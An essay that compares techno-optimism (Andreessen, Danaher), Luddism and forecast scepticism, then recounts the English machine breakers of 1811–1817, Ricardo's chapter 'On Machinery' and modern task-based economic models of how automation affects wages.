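# Techno-optimism, Luddism and scepticism about predicting the effects of technology

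## Three positions on new technology

Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. Its strongest supporters want technology to develop faster. Luddism is opposition to particular machines, or to the terms on which owners introduce them. It is named after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1817, and the word is also used loosely for any opposition to technology. Forecast scepticism is the view that specific long-range forecasts of a technology's social effects, whether hopeful or fearful, deserve little confidence.

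The three positions mainly address different questions, so they do not fall on a single line with scepticism in the middle. Techno-optimists care most about whether technology is good on balance, and Luddites about who gains and who loses from a given machine. Forecast scepticism is a view about whether anyone can foresee the outcome. Everybody ends up arguing about whether to alter the pace of technological change, because governments and firms have to decide that.

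### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known recent statement of techno-optimism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its many short declarations, a lot of which begin "We believe", make it read like a creed, but it also contains an argument.

Marc Andreessen argues that everything good comes from economic growth, and that growth can come only from more people, more use of natural resources, or technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, he argues, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He believes the gains spread widely because technology makes workers more productive and markets pay workers according to what they produce. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it generates, with the rest going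 to everyone else. He expects the number of jobs to keep growing because human wants have no limit.

Andreessen then applies this to artificial intelligence. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". For the same reason, he counts among his enemies the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone measures against it. He blames it for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale.

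The last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones alone. If technology has been the main source of growth for three hundred years, stopping it altogether would be a disaster. But it doesn't follow that every delay to every technology causes more deaths than it prevents, because a delay also postpones whatever harm the technology does and may give people time to reduce that harm. Andreessen therefore also needs to assume either that the harms of AI are small compared with the benefits or that waiting does nothing to reduce them. He mostly takes this for granted. His manifesto presents "existential risk" and "trust and safety" as slogans of a six-decade campaign of demoralisation, and he doesn't reply to either separately.

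In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics blogger Noah Smith endorses the manifesto but points out that "optimism" can mean believing that there is a lot of useful technology left to discover, or that new technology will make the world better. Smith is an optimist about autonomous drones only in the first sense, because he expects huge advances but thinks armies will be the main users. He also separates passive optimists, who think progress will come whatever people do, from active ones, who think it depends on good policy, and he puts himself mostly among the active.

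Smith agrees with Andreessen that most of the benefit of an invention goes to people who did nothing to create it. Andreessen takes this to show that markets are generous. Smith draws the textbook conclusion that markets will therefore invest too little in invention, so governments should pay for more research, whereas Andreessen lists "statism" among his enemies.

### What a techno-optimist has to believe

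In *Techno-Optimism*, published a year before the manifesto, the philosopher John Danaher tried to work out what a techno-optimist is committed to. He starts from pessimism, which philosophers have studied more closely. A pessimist thinks the bad prevails over the good, an optimist thinks the good prevails over the bad, and a techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail. Danaher means technology in general, since optimism about one gadget is a much less interesting view.

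The stance can be strong or weak, depending on how far the good outweighs the bad, how sure the optimist is, and how much of the work technology does. In the strong form, the good is certain to prevail by a long distance, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In the weak form, it is possible that the good will prevail by a small margin, with technology as one important contributor. Whatever the strength, Danaher argues, the case for techno-optimism needs four premises:

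1. Facts: what the world is like now, or will be like.
2. Values: the standards for judging those facts good or bad.
3. Evaluation: by those standards, the good prevails.
4. Technology: technology plays a key role in making the third premise true.

Danaher uses *Enlightenment Now*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, as his model of how to make the optimist's case about the present. Pinker collects evidence of some 250 to 300 years of improvement in life expectancy, child mortality, poverty, disease and much else. He deliberately covers many kinds of improvement, so that a critic who thinks money is a poor measure of a good life still has to account for the fall in child mortality, and few critics will go so far as to deny that anything has value.

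Danaher also takes up the complaint that people adapt to whatever they have and soon want more. He thinks this is a fair point about happiness but a weak one about longer lives or less absolute poverty, which remain improvements after people get used to them.

The environmental objection is harder to settle. Optimists say that technology lets economies grow while using less material. One of their examples is the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. Critics answer that total resource use has kept rising, because lighter cans don't help if people make vastly more of them. Both observations can be correct, but whether growth can last depends on total resource use.

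Two further objections weaken the strong form of techno-optimism the most. The first is that technology is not sufficient for a good outcome. People can use the same machines well or badly, as nuclear weapons show, so a society also needs institutions that pick out the ideas worth building. Danaher fully concedes this. The second is that optimism about the future requires predictions that nobody can make. We can perhaps predict a few years ahead, but Danaher calls our knowledge beyond that "dubious" and describes the objection as "in a sense, unassailable". We therefore cannot be certain that the good will prevail. He adds that pessimists have the same problem, because they also need to know how things will turn out.

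He instead defends a techno-optimism based on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology could help good prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people choose to do together. Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to act, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

The argument depends most on the third claim, that belief promotes success, which has weaker support than the others. Danaher cites research in which people with HIV or breast cancer who held positive beliefs about their own agency tended to do better. These findings are about individuals, whereas a confident society might build better institutions or might skip the safety checks. Fear also motivates people, as it does anti-nuclear campaigners. The modest version therefore seems to me a respectable defence of hope and effort, but it gives little guidance on how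 fast to proceed, since someone could accept all of it and still want a particular technology held back for ten years.

A philosopher who replied to Danaher in the same journal argued that he had defined techno-optimism wrongly. On this view, someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never asked whether the world's good outweighs its bad, so optimism should mean expecting improvement. Danaher had anticipated this objection. He argued that if a miserable world stays miserable except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, it has improved, but nobody would call that grounds for optimism. His critic's better argument is that the debate is about whether to unleash technology or restrain it, and to decide that, people need to know only whether it will make things better or worse.

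The critic's refined definition also accounts for risk. It counts someone as an optimist about a technology if she thinks that its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely and how desirable they are, make its arrival preferable to the status quo. Someone who thinks a technology has an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity is therefore a pessimist about it, even though she thinks it will probably turn out well.

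This definition is more useful for arguments about policy, because people can decide whether to license a drug without first adding up all the good and evil in the world. But it doesn't distinguish between preferring that a technology arrive and preferring that it arrive soon. It also requires at least rough probabilities, which forecast sceptics doubt anyone has.

### Three uses of "Luddite"

Historians use "Luddite" for the machine breakers of 1811–1817, who signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who probably never existed. In everyday speech, according to Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2022), a Luddite is someone opposed to change, especially technological change. Andreessen uses this sense as an insult when he writes of "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) quotes the investor David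 Friedberg, who called the idea that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea", though the label is not evidence about whether it will.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddite rebellion, told NPR that the use of "Luddite" as an insult goes back to the trials, where prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow argues in *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature* (2022) that smashing looms was the Luddites' tactic, not their goal, much as the Boston Tea Party was not a campaign to abolish tea.

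In the third use, people apply the word to themselves. The founding text is Chellis Glendinning's *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, published in the American magazine *Utne Reader* in 1990 and available in full from the Anarchist Library. Its first principle is that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology". The others are that all technologies are political, because powerful interests shape them to suit themselves, and that personal convenience is a poor guide to their value. For example, a person who couldn't live without her word processor may not be thinking of the workers poisoned in the electronics plant. Glendinning wants people to ask what is lost, and by whom, as well as what is gained.

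She then names six kinds of technology to dismantle: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer. In their place she wants things like community solar, wind and water power, on a scale that their users can understand. A list that long is hard to reconcile with the first principle, at least as most people would understand "anti-technology", and it goes well beyond the frames and looms of the original movement. The two manifestos even use the same phrase in opposite ways. Glendinning quotes the old promise of nuclear energy "too cheap to meter" as an example of the utopian language producers use to sell their inventions. Andreessen, thirty-three years later, uses the phrase for what he hopes to achieve with energy and intelligence.

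Neo-Luddites have never had a single programme. Kirkpatrick Sale, another writer who took the name, smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage in January 1995, according to Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*, and the Unabomber's killings by post damaged the reputation of the whole label. The present revival is milder. Students have started Luddite clubs and given up smartphones, and activists in New York organised a "Summer of Ludd" in 2026 with events free of social media. Merchant's version is mostly about power at work. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses AI as the latest tool bosses use to deskill workers and weaken their position. Someone who holds that view need not want any machine dismantled and might be satisfied with better terms for workers.

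### Forecast scepticism, and holding two positions at once

Forecast sceptics think nobody can predict with much confidence how a major technology will affect society over the long run, because the effects depend on later inventions, institutions and choices that no one can yet foresee. For example, nobody at the start of printing foresaw what the press would bring. Sceptics can accept short-range forecasts, and their view does not imply that things will go well or badly.

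Sceptics tend to apply their scepticism selectively. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen criticises people who predict that AI will destroy humanity, and recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) warn mainly against overestimating how fast technology will advance and how much good it will do. Both arguments rely on the same principle, which a consistent sceptic has to apply even to the forecasts she likes.

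Scepticism is about what people can know, so it is compatible with almost any view about what they should do. Cowen also believes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and he wants to go ahead. This is in some tension with his scepticism, since a judgement about the overall balance is also a forecast, though a vague one. Doctorow (2023), in *SF Doesn't Predict, It Contests*, starts from the same doubt ("No one can predict") but reaches the opposite conclusion. When Mark Zuckerberg presents the metaverse, a virtual world in which people would spend their days, as inevitable, Doctorow advises honing "our Luddite reflex" and refusing. If the future is open, nobody has to accept a company's version of it. Andreessen, quoting the physicist David Deutsch, also insists that the future is open, but takes this as a reason to build.

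A person can also be both a techno-optimist and a Luddite. The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, called himself a neo-Luddite while admitting that he loved films and electricity and admired the genius behind his word processor. He saw no inconsistency, and he was right, because technology can make humanity much better off overall while a particular machine, introduced on an employer's terms, ruins a particular group of workers. Andreessen's 98% could be exactly right even if a stocking knitter in Nottingham lost his living.

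## What the English machine breakers did and demanded

The Luddites' campaign began in March 1811 and petered out in early 1817, with most of the machine breaking happening before the summer of 1812. Workers in three trades took part: stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties, cloth finishers in the West Riding of Yorkshire, and cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire. People in all three regions used the name of Ned Ludd, but they faced different machines and made different demands.

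### Nottinghamshire: wide frames and old prices

In the stocking trade, merchants called hosiers gave out work to knitters, most of them in villages, and paid by the piece. Few knitters owned the stocking frame, the hand-worked machine they knitted on. Most rented one by the week and owed the rent whether or not they had work.

Adrian Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006) reconstructs the machine breakers' complaints largely from Home Office files and local newspapers. Hosiers were cutting piece rates as the market shrank. People from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out as an investment, which drew in too many knitters. According to *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), Kevin Binfield's edition of the Luddites' letters and songs, some hosiers also employed "colts", who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship the law required.

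The last complaint was about "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces cut out of a flat sheet of fabric, which a less skilled worker could knit on a wide frame. A proper stocking came off the frame in one piece. The knitters thought cut-ups ruined the trade's reputation. They also thought them illegal, because a charter from Charles II allowed the Framework Knitters' Company to destroy frames that made deceitful goods.

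People disagreed about the Luddites' motives even during the attacks. Knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons, and nobody had objected. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* explained that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and deceptive. The Duke of Newcastle, the Crown's representative in the county, told the Home Office that the trouble came from "a new machine" that let manufacturers employ women in place of men.

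The campaign began in early 1811, when knitters removed the jack-wires from offending frames, which stopped the frames without damaging them. They left the wires in churches as security for the employers' good behaviour, according to Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. On 11 March a crowd of villagers went to Nottingham to put their case to the hosiers, and the magistrates called out troops. That night a crowd at Arnold, a nearby village, broke fifty or sixty frames. After two more weeks of attacks, the hosiers met, condemned the violence and recommended that the trade pay the "OLD PRICES" for properly made stockings. The villages were mostly quiet that summer.

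Trade got worse in the autumn, more hosiers turned to cut-ups, and the attacks resumed. On 10 November Luddites forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell after a gunfight in which one of them died. They smashed his furniture and all his wide frames but left the standard frames alone. Later they also attacked frames that were working below the agreed prices, and some that women operated.

The letters contain the same demands. George Rowbottom, a hosier at Eastwood, received one with a drawing of a gallows. Its writer told him that nobody in four named villages would take work unless it was "full price full fashion and proper price and size". In the song "General Ludd's Triumph", Ludd is angry only at wide frames and at employers who cut the old prices.

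In November several silk hosiers agreed to pay sixpence more per pair, and the workmen published an address thanking them by name, which let everyone know whose frames were safe. But nobody could make the other hosiers keep to an agreement, so the breaking started again. Jeff Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, puts the number of frames broken at about 1,000 out of 25,000, and their value at £6,000 to £10,000.

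By spring 1812 the knitters had turned to Parliament. Their leader Gravener Henson and a committee petitioned for a law to regulate the trade. The Lords rejected a weakened bill in July, and Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, hoped that nobody would ever again propose a law on such a principle.

The last big attack came in June 1816 at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, Leicestershire. Heathcoat had installed a new type of lace frame, and his firm had cut wages by a third, as Katrina Navickas recounts in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*. Sixteen men under James Towle, a knitter from Basford, broke into the factory and destroyed more than fifty machines.

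### Yorkshire: the croppers

In Yorkshire the workers objected much more directly to a machine. The croppers were skilled men who used shears weighing forty or fifty pounds to cut the nap, the raised surface, off woollen cloth. The shearing frame did the same job with much less skill. A law dating from the sixteenth century banned another machine, the gig mill, which raised the nap before cutting. The croppers spent years asking Parliament to keep such laws, but it repealed them in 1809.

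They therefore had less to bargain about than the knitters, and this showed in their letters. One warned a Mr Smith, near Holmfirth, that 300 men would come and burn his buildings unless he pulled down his "detestable Shearing Frames" within a week.

From February 1812, armed men with blackened faces raided small workshops around Huddersfield. After one raid the leader called the roll, and each man answered to a number instead of a name. At Honley they smashed the shearing frame of James Brook, who had already taken it apart because he feared the raiders, and left all his other shears undamaged. By early April most of the small masters had either dismantled their shearing frames or lost them.

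The large mills were harder to attack. About 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on 9 April. Three nights later a large force attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fired on them from behind stone breastworks and mortally wounded two. Some of the croppers then set out to murder mill owners. Cartwright survived an ambush, but in late April gunmen fatally shot another owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. After that the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

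### Lancashire and Cheshire: looms and bread

The cotton weavers targeted the steam-powered loom, which had only recently become profitable for coarse cloth. They had tried and failed to negotiate limits on its use. In April 1812 a letter from "General Justice" gave the Stockport manufacturer Thomas Garside seven days to remove his dressing machines, which prepared yarn for the power looms. The writer said he would already have burned the factory if other "Industrious Masters" had not rented parts of it.

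That month the attacks on looms merged with food riots and political protest. A crowd of about 3,000 destroyed the looms at a steam-weaving factory near Stockport. Two men in women's clothes, who called themselves "General Ludd's wives", led a tour of the district to demand food and money. At Middleton the defenders of Daniel Burton's mill killed five attackers, and the next day a crowd burned his house. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

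Many of these people did not have jobs that looms threatened. Only two of the men who died in the fighting at Middleton worked in cotton, and the others included two miners, a baker and a glazier.

### War, food prices and the ban on unions

War and economic hardship help explain why the breaking started when it did. The machines alone don't, since wide frames were old and some Yorkshire mills had used shearing frames for years. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and from 1807 the government tried to blockade ports under French control through decrees called the Orders in Council. The United States objected and in 1809 closed its harbours to British ships, which hurt the cotton and woollen trades. A speculative boom then collapsed, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor.

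Knitters in the coarser branches earned about seven shillings a week when a four-pound loaf cost more than one shilling, according to Matthew Roberts's *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* (2017). Landowners had also enclosed much of the common land around the villages, so families had fewer ways to get by when wages fell. Binfield thinks food prices and lost markets mattered more than machines, and that machines were simply the easiest thing to attack.

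Workers had few lawful ways to press for better terms. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 punished workers for any form of association, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, and Parliament repealed them only in 1824. Workers still organised. The croppers had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and the cotton weavers had run a regional strike in 1808. But the ban made open bargaining risky and gave people a reason to sign as Ned Ludd.

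### Troops, spies and the gallows

Frame breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation, usually to Australia, under an Act of 1788. In February 1812 the government proposed the death penalty. The MP Charles Bathurst told the House of Commons that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, but it was law by early March.

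George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, had warned the Home Office that the new law would backfire, because his informers had told him they would stop talking once their evidence could get a man hanged. The judges at the Nottingham assizes that month had to use the old law, because the accused had broken the frames before the new law passed.

The army did more to suppress the Luddites. Its deployment is usually put at 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and one estimate that includes the local militia is 35,000. General Maitland marched 7,000 men through Manchester as a show of strength, and he and the magistrates sent spies into Luddite groups. In January 1813 a special court at York tried the Yorkshire Luddites, and George Mellor and others were hanged for the murder of Horsfall and the attacks. Horn counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in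 1812 and 1813. Lancashire juries, by contrast, acquitted dozens, and the government offered pardons there to men who would swear loyalty.

The movement faded partly because of repression, but also because the government withdrew the Orders in Council, food became somewhat cheaper, and some employers made concessions.

### What the historians disagree about

Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase that set the terms of the modern debate. He studied more than a century of disputes through employers' petitions to Parliament and officials' letters, and found weavers and miners who did not object to any machine but destroyed property to win higher wages. Where workers were scattered over dozens of villages and had no strike fund, smashing the equipment was the surest way to stop work.

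His best evidence on the knitters is an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. The knitters had gone on strike against one firm whose workers mostly owned their frames. Other firms rented frames to their workers, and the clerk thought breaking the frames was probably the most effective weapon against those firms. He was unsympathetic to the knitters, which makes his account of their reasoning more credible.

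In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson argued that the Luddites were fighting over more than wages. Parliament, he wrote, was scrapping the old laws that protected working people and imposing the free market on them against their will, and the Luddites were defending rights they believed they had. He called Luddism a "quasi-insurrectionary movement", always on the edge of revolutionary aims. He wanted to rescue the stocking knitter and the cropper from "the enormous condescension of posterity", meaning the habit of judging people by whether history went their way. His notes, which the French collective Pièces et main d'œuvre reprints in translation, cite Home Office papers, the York trials, newspapers and the papers of Earl Fitzwilliam.

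The claim about revolution drew the most criticism. Malcolm Thomis, in a 1970 history, found almost no link between the machine breakers and radical politics. John Dinwiddy concluded in 1979 that trade and politics became entangled in the later stages in the northern counties, but not in the Midlands. The letters fit Dinwiddy's view. The Nottinghamshire writers mostly appeal to the charter and to custom, whereas the writer of the letter to Mr Smith in Yorkshire blames the Prince Regent for keeping the old ministers, which "left us no hopes of any Change for the better". Randall attributes this difference to the croppers having already lost, while the knitters still hoped that Parliament or the hosiers would listen.

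Roberts challenges the picture of machine breakers as disciplined craftsmen that runs through much of this work. He mapped 151 incidents from the two main waves in the Midlands and found that only 16 of the 123 in Nottinghamshire took place in Nottingham itself. The rest were in villages and small towns, where men could gather in the woods and escape across the fields. Machine breakers also burned haystacks, robbed people and in one case stabbed a woman who tried to protect her frames. He uses court records to show that village knitters were often in trouble for poaching and theft.

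Thompson suggested that one union might have been behind both the frame breaking and Henson's petition. Roberts doubts it, because the petition got 2,629 signatures in the town and only 2,078 in the rest of the county, where most of the frames were. He still thinks the violence was a rational way to force hosiers to agree to terms, so his findings weaken Thompson's account more than Hobsbawm's.

Other historians have studied people who merely feared the Luddites. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* uses the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield. In April 1812 his neighbours were taking down their threshing machines because of a rumour. Tomlinson thought this foolish, but he loaded his gun and guarded his grain stacks until nearly one in the morning, though nobody came. In May someone burned a threshing machine a few miles away and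 was never identified. Navickas rejects the older Marxist view of Luddism as a stage in the growth of class consciousness, and she admits that her own case for a rural Luddism is impressionistic.

All of these historians depend on records of events that the participants tried to keep secret. Anyone could sign a letter "Ludd", and a threat sent to a Gloucestershire clothier in May 1812 turned out to be the work of a fifteen-year-old employee. Spies had a reason to exaggerate, as did magistrates who wanted more troops. One magistrate's spies told him that 823 weavers had sworn the Luddite oath and 250 had weapons, figures that nobody can check. Confessions came from men trying to avoid execution.

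Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, which he takes as a sign of public sympathy. Roberts points out that witnesses were also afraid of reprisals. The sources provide good evidence of which machines the Luddites broke and what they publicly demanded, but poor evidence of how many people took part, who gave orders and how many wanted a revolution.

### Did the Luddites fear technology?

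The economic historian Robert Skidelsky wrote in a 2014 Project Syndicate column that the Luddites "blamed their misfortune on the machines themselves". The idea dates back at least to *Self-Help* (1859), in which Samuel Smiles described workers whispering that lace machines were replacing them when, he said, the trade was employing many more people.

The machine breakers did not oppose technology in general. The knitters worked on machines all day, and they spared standard frames in the same room as the ones they smashed. In 1778–80, Lancashire crowds had similarly spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles and destroyed larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, whose work Horn draws on, argues that machine breakers had a considered view of which technologies suited them and were trying to influence which ones were adopted.

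The Nottinghamshire Luddites objected, roughly speaking, only to the terms on which employers used machines. Defenders of the Luddites sometimes say this of the whole movement, but it describes the croppers poorly. The whole purpose of a shearing frame was to do without croppers, so better terms would not have helped them much. The writer to Garside promised to destroy steam looms "Let Who Will be the Owners". These workers wanted particular machines gone because they predicted that the machines would destroy their livelihoods. That is a much narrower prediction than one about what technology does to society, and the economist David Ricardo later thought such fears well founded.

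### Did they achieve anything?

"The machines won," Skidelsky wrote in the same column, and in the long run he was right. The government granted none of the Luddites' demands. Parliament rejected the knitters' bill, and in 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship laws they had wanted enforced.

The machine breakers had more success locally, for a while. In March 1811, two weeks after the first attack, the hosiers promised to restore the old prices. Employers in Derbyshire gave way so quickly that the breaking hardly spread beyond the villages near the border. Small masters around Huddersfield stopped using shearing frames, and Burton announced that he would not run his looms at Middleton again.

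Some delays lasted longer. After cloth workers in Wiltshire attacked mills in 1802, manufacturers there held off using gig mills and shearing frames. Petitioners complained in 1816 that these machines, absent from Trowbridge during the war, were now increasing every day. Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 were the most successful machine breakers. He also warned that nobody can say how much of any delay the workers caused, because many small employers also disliked the new machines and were glad of an excuse not to use them.

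Horn's comparison with France suggests that the outcome depended heavily on the state. French workers wrecked machines in 1789, at the start of the Revolution, and for years afterwards the fear of popular violence discouraged manufacturers from mechanising. The British government faced no revolution, so it could send in the army to protect manufacturers who wanted to mechanise.

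## When economic theory says machines lower wages

The croppers predicted that the shearing frame would ruin them. Many economists of the time, including David Ricardo, one of the most influential, would have told them not to worry. In December 1819 the House of Commons debated a plan by the mill owner Robert Owen to settle the poor in villages, where they would farm with spades instead of ploughs and horses. Ricardo, who had become an MP that year, opposed Owen's system. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". He argued that if manufacturers made too much cloth, making it would become unprofitable, and they would move their time and capital to something else.

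By 1821 David Ricardo had changed his mind. That year he published the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* with a new chapter, "On Machinery", in which he wrote that replacing human labour with machines is "often very injurious" to labourers.

### The compensation argument

Ricardo's new chapter starts with a fair account of the opinion he had given up, which economists call the compensation argument. Suppose a better machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half the stocking makers lose their jobs. Their employer still has his capital and wants to earn something with it, so he hires people to make another product. He will find buyers because, as Adam Smith had observed, people can eat only so much but have no limit to their desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts. Stockings also get cheaper,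 so workers can buy more with the same wages.

Andreessen relies on much the same argument about jobs. But unlimited wants guarantee only a demand for goods. Workers also need employers to meet that demand by hiring people rather than buying more machines, and to do so before the workers' savings run out.

### Ricardo's capitalist

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist with £20,000 farms and manufactures necessaries. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools (fixed capital). The other £13,000 is circulating capital, the food and other necessaries that support his workers. Each year they produce £15,000 of new necessaries. He takes £2,000 as profit, a return of 10%, and has £13,000 left to employ the same people next year.

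One year he has half the men build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, but ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries.

| | Before | Year he builds the machine | Every year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at year's end | £7,000 | £14,500 | £14,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

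The capitalist still has £20,000 and still earns 10%, so he has lost nothing, but he can now spend 58% less on wages. With the machine, the remaining workers produce enough to cover their wages and his profit, so he can carry on indefinitely.

Ricardo said he had wrongly assumed that a country's net income and gross income always rise together. Net income is what landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income is the whole product, which also has to support the workers. In an earlier passage, which Marx quotes in *Theories of Surplus Value*, Ricardo had argued that if a nation's rent and profits stay the same, it doesn't matter whether it has ten or twelve million inhabitants. Similarly, the capitalist in the example doesn't care how many workers he employs as long as his profit stays the same.

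Ricardo's main example depends on a useful invention halving output, which may seem odd, so he adds a case where output rises. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he could grow a bigger crop by using the food of fifty of them to feed horses instead. He makes the switch, and unless his income grows enough for him to employ the fifty men as well, they are out of work. Ricardo concludes that workers' belief that machinery is frequently harmful to them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

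### How much did he concede?

Ricardo also offers reassurance in the same chapter. He says that he imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and that real inventions come gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings, not what they do with existing capital. Machines also make goods cheaper, so capitalists can save more out of the same profit and hire more people with the savings. He thought these savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the income that workers had lost. He firmly opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

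Economists disagree about which half of the chapter matters more. Samuel Hollander, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), emphasises the recovery, in which the rich hire more servants and new investment employs the other displaced workers. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors similarly think Ricardo expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), think Ricardo changed his mind much more than that, in response to the power loom and the collapse of handloom weavers' wages.

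Acemoglu and Johnson consider a rival explanation, that Ricardo took the idea from John Barton, who had published a similar argument in 1817. They reject it because Ricardo had dismissed Barton's reasoning in a letter that May, and they infer that events must have persuaded him later. Their inference is plausible, but people sometimes accept an argument they first dismissed, and Acemoglu and Johnson admit that nobody has identified when Ricardo changed his mind.

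The readings differ mainly over how long the harm lasts. Ricardo says "soon" but gives no calculation to support it. In his own example, the capitalist needs another £7,500 to employ everyone again. If he saved his entire profit and spent it all on wages, this would take nearly four years, and he would have nothing to live on in the meantime. If he saved a quarter of his profit, it would take more than a decade, which a worker who lost his job at forty might reasonably consider permanent.

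### The task model

Modern economists no longer treat wages as a stock of food that employers set aside in advance. The most influential current account of automation comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. In their model, new technology affects the demand for labour in three ways:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did.
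- The productivity effect is the rise in demand that follows when automation cuts costs. The industry may sell more and need more people for the tasks it hasn't automated, or its customers may spend the savings elsewhere.
- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when a technology creates new tasks for people.

Cotton spinning shows how strong the productivity effect can be. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. Many hand spinners lost their work. But cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and Acemoglu and Johnson explain that hand weaving expanded enough to absorb many of the spinners. They think this good outcome shaped Ricardo's early views. The power loom then automated weaving as well, and this time no neighbouring trade could absorb the weavers. New tasks did not become widespread in Britain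 until after about 1850.

The model also gives a test of whether wages rise. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, so the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose each worker produces £100 and the labour share is 70%, which makes the average wage £70. If automation reduces the labour share to 60%, output per worker has to rise by more than 16.7% before the average wage rises, because 60% of £116.67 is £70. If output per worker rises by only 10%, the economy is richer but the average wage falls to £66.

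Automation raises the average wage only if output grows enough to more than offset the fall in labour's share of income. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2025) uses a version of the task model in which income divides evenly across tasks, so the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do. Automating another tenth of all tasks could then cut that share from 70% to 60%. If machines do those tasks at 1/*x* of the cost of people, output rises by a factor of *x* to the power 0.1. A machine that halves the cost therefore raises output by only about 7%, and the average wage falls by 8%. For wages to rise, the machines have to cost just over a fifth as much as the workers, or less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology that replaces people without saving much money "so-so" automation, and in their model this is the kind that hurts workers most.

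### Why productivity and pay can part

The belief that productivity raises pay usually rests on average productivity, or output per worker. But a profit-seeking firm bases hiring and pay on marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. Suppose a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 packers with robots and ships as many parcels as before. Output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh packer would add very little, so the firm has no reason to hire one or to pay the other ten more.

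Economists often assume a Cobb-Douglas production function with fixed shares for labour and capital, in which average and marginal productivity always rise in proportion. This assumption fails under automation, which changes the shares.

Techno-optimists have a better argument, which assumes that firms compete, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that machines cost the same however many firms buy. Competition then prevents firms from keeping the savings from automation, and the makers of machines don't get them either, because the price of machines hasn't risen. The savings therefore go to workers, and the average wage rises. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that average and marginal productivity move together under these conditions. But the argument depends on whether the supply of capital can expand without raising the price of machines. It may do so over decades as people save and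 invest, which is roughly what Ricardo expected, but it is unlikely to do so in the first few years.

They add that even when marginal productivity rises, workers may need bargaining power to get a share of the gains, a condition Ricardo left out. British workers had little bargaining power under the Combination Acts, when most of them also had no vote.

### How much should governments slow automation?

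If machines hurt some workers and help everyone else, the standard advice is to allow the machines and compensate the losers. With perfect compensation, there would be no reason to tax robots. Governments usually can't compensate perfectly, because they can see how much people earn but not how much they lost because of a machine.

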